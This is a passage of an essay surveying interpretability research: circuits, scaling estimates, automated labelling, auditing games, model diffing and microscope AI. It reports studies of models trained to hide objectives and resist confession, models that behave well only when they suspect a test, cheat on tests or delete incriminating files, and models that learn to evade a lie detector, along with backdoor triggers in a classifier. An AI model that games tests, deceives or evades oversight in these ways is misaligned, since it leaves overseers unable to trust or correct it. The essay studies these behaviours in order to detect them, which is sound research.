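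Colin and colleagues compared six models and concluded that readability is unrelated to performance, but six models are too few to establish that. On classification and segmentation, the better models tended to be less readable, though the relationship was not statistically significant. Features concentrated in part of a picture were clearly easier to read than those spread across it. The researchers also suggested that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. This resembles the far end of Olah's curve, except that these models are not superhuman in general.

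### Size, measured by a language model

For language models, the main evidence comes from OpenAI. In May 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues, who included Cammarata and Goh from the old Clarity team, published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their method used GPT-4 in place of human readers:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text, along with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
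2. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activations on other passages.
3. The score is, roughly, the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. A perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

Bills and colleagues applied this to models of the GPT-3 family with between 98 million and 6.7 billion parameters. Scores tended to fall as the models grew. Later layers scored worse than earlier ones, and larger models have more layers.

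They warned that the method might be at fault rather than the models. A neuron in a late layer may respond to whatever makes a certain next word likely, which is hard to describe as a property of the text so far. GPT-4 may also have missed concepts that a more patient reader would have found. Still, neither this experiment nor those on vision models found the improvement in interpretability that Olah had expected beyond InceptionV1. If neurons are no easier to read in a larger model, the work grows at least as fast as the number of neurons.

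### Recurring patterns

Olah borrowed the term "motif" from systems biology, where researchers such as Uri Alon had simplified biological networks by looking for recurring patterns. One motif in InceptionV1 was the union, as in the dog-head circuit. Equivariance, the symmetry among rotated copies of a feature, saved far more work. Olah estimated that it simplified the curve circuit by a factor of 50. If four savings of that size could be combined, they would cover a factor of 3.5 million, since 50⁴ is 6.25 million.

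The calculation is less encouraging than it looks, because the work on the curve circuit already relied on one of those reductions. The team understood the circuit's 50,000 parameters by working through the equivalent of about 1,000. The same reduction would leave GPT-3 with the equivalent of 3.5 billion, which is still 3.5 million times as many as in the curve circuit. Motifs narrow this gap only if they reduce the work by a larger factor in a large model than they did in the curve circuit.

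Motifs seem to save less work in language models than in vision models. Pictures have an obvious symmetry, because a rotated edge is still an edge, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for sentences. The closest known cases involve things that come in cycles. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another, and that two of the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. One explanation can then cover all seven days or all twelve months, but this is only a small part of what the model does. Induction heads are a more useful motif, since someone who knows them can recognize them in a new model.

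### Structures larger than a circuit

Olah explained that knowing the large-scale structure of a model could save work, just as a doctor who suspects a heart problem doesn't need to examine the foot. If researchers could find the part that handles social reasoning, they could study it closely for signs of manipulation and largely ignore the part that recognizes fruit.

*Transparency and AGI safety*, a January 2021 post reviewing the circuits programme, proposed a procedure along these lines. The work of labelling every neuron grows with both the network and its training data. The post suggested first finding groups of tightly connected neurons, then watching which groups become active on sample inputs, much as neuroscientists scan a brain, and then labelling the neurons in the most active groups. It also warned that anyone who studies a group alone may miss the effects of the many small weights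 that connect it to neurons elsewhere.

The Clarity team had already noticed some structure of this kind, and the last articles in the Circuits thread described two examples. *Branch Specialization* examined networks whose designers had split a layer into separate branches, and found that similar neurons tended to gather in the same branch. In AlexNet's first layer, one branch holds mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mostly colour detectors. *Weight Banding* examined the final convolutional layers of several classifiers, where the weights form horizontal stripes. These models average over all positions in the picture just before classifying it, and the stripes seem to preserve some information about vertical position that the averaging would otherwise destroy. When the researchers turned the training pictures on their side, the stripes became vertical.

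Both effects are real, but they come from the designers' choices, and neither helps researchers find the part of a network that does a particular job. Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for divisions that nobody had designed. Using a standard graph clustering algorithm, they found that many trained networks split into groups more cleanly than comparable random networks. A member of the team reported in the discussion under *Transparency and AGI safety* that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, seemed to strengthen this tendency. But the algorithm finds the groups from their connections alone, so researchers still have to work out what each group does.

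In language models the results are mixed. Mixture-of-experts models have separate blocks by design, but when Mistral AI checked its Mixtral model in 2024, it found no obvious division by topic, such as one block for biology and another for law. The choice of block seemed to depend more on syntax. Results from autoencoder features are more hopeful. In the same year, Yuxiao Li and colleagues at MIT found that features that tend to be active on the same texts also lie near one another, and that those for mathematics and code form a sort of lobe. This is close to the map that Olah wanted. To ignore one region, however, an auditor must know that nothing in it affects the region being audited, and nobody has been able to guarantee that in a model whose layers all write to one shared residual stream.

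### Starting from a model that is already understood

Developers usually build a new version of a model by training an old one further. If researchers understood the old version, they would need to study only what had changed. The Clarity team called this model diffing, after the tool programmers use to list the differences between two files. At CVPR, Olah mentioned Goh's unpublished work on it. Hubinger hoped an overseer could also use it to see how a model changes during training.

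The idea lay mostly dormant until October 2024, when Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both models share one list of features, but each feature has a separate direction in each model, d_A in the old one and d_B in the new. The ratio

‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

is then close to 0 for a feature found only in the old model, 1 for one found only in the new, and 0.5 for one that both use equally.

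Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues tried this in 2025 on a small Gemma model before and after its training as a chatbot. The ratio assigned many features to the chatbot alone that actually existed in both versions, because the penalty for active features had pushed one of the two directions towards zero. A different way of enforcing sparsity removed most of these false differences and left some believable ones, including features for refusing a request.

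OpenAI had a more striking success that June with a simpler comparison. Its researchers trained GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code, and the model then gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. They compared how active autoencoder features were before and after this training. One feature that had become more active was associated with morally dubious characters in the original model's texts. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced malicious replies, and suppressing it in the retrained model reduced them.

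So diffing can show what a particular round of training changed without a full account of either model. It helps much less with the original purpose. Researchers can combine an account of the changes with a full account of the old model to get one of the new model, but they never had a full account of the old model for large language models.

### A thousand auditors

Olah's last proposal was to employ more people. He said that if a great deal depended on neural networks, having 1,000 people audit them systematically did not seem entirely crazy. Rob Wiblin, his interviewer, replied that the number could just as well be 100,000, given how many people work on making cars safe.

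Suppose a person needs ten minutes to look at a neuron and write down what it represents. InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons would then take about 1,700 hours, less than one working year of 2,000 hours. The largest autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million features, which at the same rate would take 5.7 million hours, or about 2,800 working years. About 65 per cent of those features were never active in the researchers' sample. Leaving them out reduces the total to about 1,000 working years, or one year of work for 1,000 people.

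That is a large project but not an absurd one, and in this respect Olah was right. But its results would be limited. The features come from a single point in the middle of one model, which Anthropic withdrew in July 2025, less than a year and a half after its release. Ten minutes is also the standard of Olah's quick survey of early vision, whereas the curve detectors took months. And the auditors would have named the features without examining any of the weights between them.

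Checking the names would cost extra. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about 25,000 dollars. At the same price per unit, testing 34 million features would cost around 120 million dollars.

### Labels from a machine

In 2021, Olah called automation a good fallback but not his favourite option. His objection was partly aesthetic, since he liked the idea of humans understanding things. He also worried that combining immature ideas from alignment research with immature ideas about circuits would create many points of failure.

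Two years later, Bills and colleagues used their method to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, which would have taken a person about 25 years at ten minutes each. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million autoencoder features would cost about 1,300 dollars with an open model, compared with about 200,000 dollars using earlier methods. At the same rate, 34 million features would cost around 30,000 dollars, so the labour that had seemed to be the obstacle was now one of the cheaper parts of a project.

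The explanations were often poor, and only a little over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. Explanations by human contractors did not score well either, so the neurons were part of the problem. Jing Huang and colleagues then tested the highest-scoring explanations more strictly in 2023. They checked whether each neuron responded to everything its explanation covered and nothing else, and whether changing its activation affected the model's use of the concept. Even these explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the explanations suggested.

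Autoencoder features are easier to label, but a good label is useful only if the feature behaves consistently. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. When the request was slightly reworded, the most active features had labels about workplace culture, and an auditor relying on the labels would have let it through.

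To measure this, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase in five small language models. If the two lists share k features, the overlap is k/(40 − k), which is 1 for identical lists. They searched for damaging paraphrases, so the results do not represent typical ones. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average overlap across layers was between 0.13 and 0.54, or about 5 to 14 shared features out of 20, depending on the model and the kind of features. Part of the change came from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its prediction for 21 per cent of even the smallest changes in wording.

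Automation also didn't advance the other half of Olah's programme, which was to work out how features combine into algorithms. A program can label millions of features, but people still have to work out how they combine, as they did with Chinchilla's components. People also have to read the labels. At ten words each, 34 million labels would run to 340 million words, which would take one person 11 working years to read at 250 words a minute.

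### What became of complete reverse engineering

By 2025, some researchers had concluded that the aim was wrong. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published that May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that people understand complex systems such as the weather or the brain through their large-scale behaviour, and that it may be impossible to compress a huge model into an explanation a person could grasp. They recommended starting from representations spread across the whole network instead of from its smallest parts. This challenges the comparison with the Linux kernel. Olah would accept an explanation too large for one person to hold in their head, provided that every part was clear, but Hendrycks and Hiscott doubted that the parts would ever add up to a useful account of the whole.

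The most influential change of direction came from inside the field, when Neel Nanda and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. They wrote that over the previous year they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering because its progress had been disappointing. They now begin with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI and choose a task on which they can measure success. They try the simplest method first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and turn to complicated tools only if that fails. They consider a mechanism worth understanding when doing so helps with the task. One reason for the change was the team's own finding that simple probes recognized harmful requests better than autoencoder features did.

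Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defended the original goal in the same month. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compared understanding a network to debugging a program. A programmer who doesn't know the cause of a fault can patch the symptom, but the fault may return in another form. Gao also disputed the claim that progress in the ambitious work cannot be measured. Researchers can check whether their circuits are becoming smaller and whether they still reproduce the model's behaviour, and he thought the field had advanced on both measures.

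The disagreement depends partly on how different future models will be. If their faults are similar to those of today's models, a probe that works now is enough, and as new models appear, DeepMind's team can test whether this is so. If a later model has a fault nobody has thought to test for, only something like Gao's fuller understanding is likely to reveal it. But for now the argument for complete understanding rests mainly on small models that he trained specially to be readable, by a method too expensive for commercial use.

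Colin and colleagues also want models that are readable by design, but by less drastic means. They point to DINOv3, whose training encourages features tied to particular parts of a picture. DINOv3 was among the most capable models they tested and was easier to read than its predecessor. If that holds more widely, developers might be able to make models somewhat more readable without the drawbacks of Gao's approach, but this would still fall far short of a complete account.

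Ladner and Althoff write that researchers study a replacement network because methods that trace circuits in the model itself do not yet scale to the largest language models, and that researchers usually check only on ordinary text that the replacement matches the original. They keep the earlier demand for rigour and want a mathematical guarantee of how far the two networks can differ over a whole set of possible inputs. For GPT-2 they obtained a separate guarantee for each layer, and the differences were larger in later layers. Retraining the replacement for one layer cut the guaranteed limit by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to survive a change of wording. They could not yet carry the guarantee from the first layer to the last, even in a model as small as GPT-2.

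## The uses expected of a readable model, from auditing to microscope AI

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes four practical uses for a readable network. Auditing before release mattered most to Olah, followed by deliberate design, feedback during training and microscope AI, which means looking inside a model for what it has learned about the world. Some of these uses may not require a complete account of the network.

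Auditing fits easily into how companies already build models, but microscope AI would change what they build. Olah put microscope AI last because he doubted that it could compete.

### Auditing games

If developers audit a model and find that it has learned a dangerous substitute for what they wanted, they can discard it and train another. Hubinger noted that this works only if the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools used to audit it.

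The Clarity team wanted tools that find problems reliably, and it measured progress with a game for two researchers. One alters a network, for example to make it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. The other gets only the altered network and must use interpretability tools to work out exactly what changed, without looking at the network's mistakes. This restriction makes the game realistic, because ordinary testing reveals such a flaw only if somebody happens to test a picture with both animals.

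Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a version of the game with 1,000 participants. They planted 12 flaws in an image classifier, a ResNet-50. Small patches triggered some of the flaws. For example, a smiley made the network label the image "bullfrog". Other triggers were the style of the whole picture, such as an elephant-skin texture that produced the label "ice cream", or an everyday object, such as a fork that produced "cicada". The researchers used nine methods to generate images that might reveal each trigger. Participants looked at the images and picked the trigger from eight options.

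Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average across the 12 flaws, and none revealed the style triggers. Feature visualizations made with the Fourier basis, which Olah and his co-authors had used in 2017, showed no convincing sign of working. Casper and colleagues also visualized the ten inner neurons that contributed most to the wrong label, which is roughly where a circuits researcher might start. These images helped less than visualizations of the output neuron for that label. Casper and colleagues thought the network probably recognizes a trigger through several neurons together, and that pictures of single inner neurons mostly distract.

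The participants were members of the public who saw pictures but no weights, so the study doesn't test reverse engineering as a whole. But they only had to choose from a list, and planted flaws tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding a real flaw could well be harder.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the game with a language model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. The result was encouraging for auditing in general, but it matters how the auditors succeeded.

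Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) returns to a game of this kind, in which one hidden motive produces dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. Some interpretability tools had already helped auditors win the game, but they did so by helping trace the habits back to the training data responsible. In a real audit, the relevant data might be extremely rare, or the behavior might not come from any particular data.

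Anthropic therefore tried a tool that turns activations into text. It consists of two further copies of the model. One copy reads an activation h and writes an explanation of it, and the other tries to recover h from the explanation alone:

h → explanation → ĥ.

Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h, so an explanation scores well if it carries the information needed to rebuild the activation, even if it isn't strictly true. Auditors with this tool and no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

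A single altered model can't show how far such results generalize. In 2021 Hubinger had proposed automating the auditor's part, and *AuditBench* does this with 56 altered models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

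The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. Success rose most, to 58 per cent, when a helper model wrote many varied beginnings of texts for the model under investigation to continue, a method that doesn't require looking inside the model. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on those trained more strictly against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models.

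One exception was a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by talking to the model, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs when a helper model supplied the opening words of the tested model's replies.

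The agent itself caused some of the failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues thought more capable agents might make better use of such evidence. They also warned that narrow training like theirs leaves traces that may make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones.

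In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected thousands of odd responses to real users' requests and had an agent investigate each by editing the request. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The original names had apparently caused the misreading.

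The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, the new tool that writes explanations, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. All three had helped in auditing games, but none improved the predictions for either of the two models under study. Changing the model that made the predictions didn't help either.

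The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the request and the resulting behaviour, but the written explanations included the causal link between them in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it existed. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a secret motive, and anyone with the model could try the edit. But the circuits researchers had wanted explanations that predict what happens when something changes, and on this test the conversation alone was as good a guide as the activations.

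### Internal evidence in system cards

Companies publish system cards to describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 System Card* was the company's first to assess in detail whether the models' behaviour and aims were what the company intended. Later cards used interpretability to examine whether a model behaves well because it suspects a test, which behaviour alone can't settle.

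Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a set of 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80 it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represent this suspicion. They took some from sparse autoencoders, including a feature for fake or suspicious content that had become more active during training. They made others by subtracting the activations for a sentence about a real situation from those for the same sentence about a fictional one. They then suppressed each direction v by subtracting a multiple of it from the activations at every token:

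h′ = h − αv.

Suppressing any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, in at most 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios. When the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder directions as a control, the model never misbehaved. So some of its good conduct depended on suspecting a test. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the same scenarios without intervention, which suggests that the new model had also improved in ways that didn't depend on suspicion.

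Bad behaviour rose from zero to a few per cent in a set of scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some directions represented both suspicion and ethical behaviour, so that suppressing one also suppressed the other. In one case the altered model deleted incriminating files without the reasoning that usually precedes such an act, and the intervention may simply have damaged its ability to think the situation through.

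In 2026 Anthropic used its explanation tool in the audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* again includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the explanations indicated that 16 per cent of the time it suspected it was being tested, though it never said so. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 per cent in conversations with ordinary users, so the tool doesn't report suspicion indiscriminately. But the tool might still be reacting to how artificial the tests look, even if the model concludes nothing from that. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations included thoughts about avoiding detection.

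This is probably the best case so far for using interpretability in audits, because questioning a model or giving it more scenarios can't easily reveal a suspicion that is missing from its output. But the developer made these findings about its own models, and nobody knows for certain what the models suspected.

### Better designs and feedback during training

Olah compared machine learning to building bridges by piling up wood. Once people have seen engineers analyse the structure of one bridge, he said, they start to find the lack of analysis elsewhere alarming. He thought that the safety benefits of deliberate design would outweigh any harm from speeding up progress. In 2019, his best example of interpretability improving a design was modest. Researchers had removed a checkerboard pattern from generated images after tracing it to one operation in the network. A less encouraging example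 came from InceptionV1, where the team noticed that a cluster of neurons for curved surfaces formed in one place. They considered whether adding neurons there might improve the network's handling of three-dimensional shape. Meanwhile, Olah wrote, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. More recent successes look like repairs. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, written explanations of its activations helped Anthropic find the training data responsible.

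In 2018 *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, by Olah and several co-authors, proposed giving models feedback on their reasoning, much as teachers ask students to show their work. It also warned that training a model to look right in an interface could lead to "the model fooling us". In 2025 Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI tested this by using a lie detector, which reads a model's activations, to help choose which answers to reward in training. Under one training method, some models learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85 per cent of the time. The models became honest instead if the detector detected enough lies or if training kept them close to their original state. In 2026 researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, rewarded a Gemma model according to internal signs of whether its claims were true, and reported that it became 58 per cent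 less likely to make things up. The warning was therefore justified, but researchers can avoid the problem, at least when they can check which statements are false.

### A microscope instead of an agent

With microscope AI, people would study a network to learn about whatever its training data describes, whereas they usually study one to learn about the network itself. Olah had written in a 2015 essay that pictures of a network's representations are a bit like a telescope. He said that one learns something about the telescope by using it, but that the remarkable part is what one learns about the stars.

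In December 2017, Shan Carter and the physicist Michael Nielsen published a related idea in the Distill article *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They wanted people to use what a model had learned as a tool for their own thinking. One of their examples was a model that generates each font from a list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for ordinary fonts from the average for bold ones gives a direction for boldness, and a slider along that direction makes any font bolder. A designer who moves the slider can see what the model has learned about bold type, including that it involves more than thicker lines. Olah said that this work had deeply influenced the idea of microscope AI, and that Nick Cammarata had invented the name.

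Olah liked to explain microscope AI with Google Translate. Someone who types in a sentence to get a translation is using the system as an oracle, for its answers. A linguist using it as a microscope would have access to everything it has implicitly learned about the two languages, without needing its translations. An agent, unlike an oracle, acts by itself, for example by writing to a foreign supplier and placing an order.

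Microscope AI would involve training a model to predict some body of data, inspecting the model, and letting people decide what to do with what they find. Olah thought the AI safety community had too readily accepted that somebody has to build agents, despite their dangers. He considered agents much more prone to accidents than models that only learn to predict.

One reader of Hubinger's post argued that a microscope would be safer because it doesn't take account of the effects of its own output, which rules out manipulation and deceit. No agent can avoid doing so, since even a robot vacuum cleaner has to predict what its movements will do. Another reader argued that an oracle needs an incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope "cannot help but understand".

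Others replied that a microscope also has to be trained, and that rewarding a model for predicting the next word correctly gives it an incentive to produce correct answers, just as an oracle has. On this view, a microscope differs from an oracle only in how people use it after training, so the safety of training is a separate problem. One participant thought that a large enough training run might be dangerous even on an isolated computer, because the learned parameters could somehow manipulate researchers who looked at them.

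Another participant half-jokingly suggested putting the computer in an underground bunker, encrypting the whole computation, and cutting the power before digging it out. He thought an ambitious system could still have left traps on the hard drive. Someone else suggested training the model on an abstract game, so that it would know nothing about people and couldn't target them. But such a model would be little help in finding the cause of Alzheimer's disease.

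These dangers all assume that a model trained to predict has acquired aims of its own. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, from May 2020, treated the main safety question for microscope AI as whether the model had any goal at all, rather than whether it had the right one. He proposed checking this with transparency tools during training. The same tools would then have to establish that the model is safe and extract what it knows, so if they missed a goal, extracting that knowledge could be dangerous.

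Hubinger thought training a microscope AI need not be a great disadvantage, because developers already trained large predictive models. Its usefulness would depend on what people wanted from AI. Insight into the world might be enough for someone making a few large decisions, but not for a company that wants a machine to do the work.

Olah largely agreed with this second point. He cited Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and mostly accepted its argument that agents will outcompete systems that only inform people. He still thought microscopes might have a chance if the field came to value understanding more highly, or if a group of developers with a long lead and very good tools could wait before building agents.

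### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

In 2019 someone asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go, belonged on his curve of readability. He could only guess, but he thought it must have abstractions human players lack, and he hoped people could understand them with some effort. DeepMind researchers later investigated this with AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's network represents many concepts chess players already use. The next step was to look for concepts that would be new to those players.

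Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, made use of both parts of AlphaZero, the neural network and the search that explores possible continuations. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. The right move probably depends on something the program learned late.
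2. Compare the continuation that AlphaZero chose with weaker ones that it considered. If zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activations t moves into the chosen and the weaker line, look for a direction v with few non-zero entries such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every t. This direction is a candidate concept. For a concept that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.
3. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for the concept, and check whether it improves on examples it hasn't seen. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
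4. Try to reconstruct v from the main directions of the network's activity on AlphaZero's games, then from those on human games. Keep the concept only if AlphaZero's games always give the better reconstruction. This eliminated another 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

Four grandmasters, all among the strongest players in the world, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved a new set based on the same concepts. There were four puzzles for each of three or four concepts in a set. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

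| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreats it to a square it could have reached directly. The grandmaster moved the bishop there directly. But the pawn move weakens the black king, which in one of the main lines lets White sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever. He had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, and he then solved two of the four new ones.

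The grandmasters sometimes failed to learn a concept. When the concept involved giving up material to gain space, one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to rules such as bringing the king to safety early, while AlphaZero, which learned without human games, treats them more flexibly.

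All four players improved, and their total rose from 13 of 52 to 24, but the numbers are small, and the fourth player's gain came from one puzzle. The grandmasters may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general, since the only correct answer was the move AlphaZero chose. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, lessons on a concept worked better than lessons on random positions from its games. A similar comparison with people would have made the result more convincing.

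The study is also only partly an example of microscope AI. The researchers looked inside the network to choose which positions to show, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, which are its output. Nobody extracted a rule that could be written down for players. The researchers could relate a concept to familiar ones, such as space and recapturing, but only the examples conveyed its full meaning. Still, the study is evidence that a network can contain ideas that experts lack but can learn, which microscope AI requires.

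### Proteins, DNA and a marker for Alzheimer's disease

Models in biology come closer than chess models to what Olah described, because most of them only make predictions and they learn from sequences that people understand much less well than chess, which has perfect records and an opponent to test ideas against. Researchers had learned a little about vision from the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, and biology offered the chance of more useful discoveries.

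In 2025 Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford published a study of ESM-2, a model from Meta that learns by filling in missing parts of proteins. With sparse autoencoders, they found up to 2,548 features per layer that correspond to known biological properties, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. They found at most 46 single neurons per layer that do. Some features were also active on proteins whose database entries didn't list the property, and several of those entries seemed to be incomplete.

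The same year, the Arc Institute and Goodfire examined Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all branches of life. It had features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that code for protein and the parts that don't, and for stretches of viral DNA in bacterial genomes, although nobody had labelled these in its training data. Both studies mainly rediscovered things biologists already knew. This is a necessary check on the method, because researchers can't trust an unfamiliar feature if the familiar ones are wrong, but biologists haven't yet learned much from it.

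In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that develops models for brain diseases, made a more ambitious claim. They studied a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' length, which they said nobody had reported as a marker for the disease before. They also built a simpler classifier based on this finding and tested it on a separate group of patients.

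If the result holds up, it is the closest example yet of what Olah had in mind. People learned something from inside a model that they can state in a sentence and test without the model. But fragment length is a sign of the disease and doesn't explain its cause. Other laboratories will also need to confirm the finding in more patients, as with any new marker.

### Discoveries from a model's output

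The AI industry has concentrated on agents. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes safety tests for models that operate a computer and write code on their own, and Sonnet 4.5 could delete files in the scenarios used to test it. Olah's second route for microscopes, in which a leading group chooses not to build agents, has not happened.

People also obtain new knowledge from these systems without looking inside them. Anthropic says that an unreleased research version of Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a certain function. It raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Mathematicians can check such a proof line by line, so there is less reason to search the model's activations for the idea. Microscope AI is more useful when a model gives a prediction without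 reasons, as the Alzheimer's model does with its score.

The newest interpretability tools also blur the distinction between a microscope and an oracle. In *AuditBench*, an AI agent decides which tools to use and interprets the results. A natural language autoencoder uses a model to put activations into words, so the reader is again relying on a model's output. That output can be wrong. One explanation cited a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. Readers can easily catch such mistakes by checking the text, but they can't check explanations of the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many explanations and try to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.
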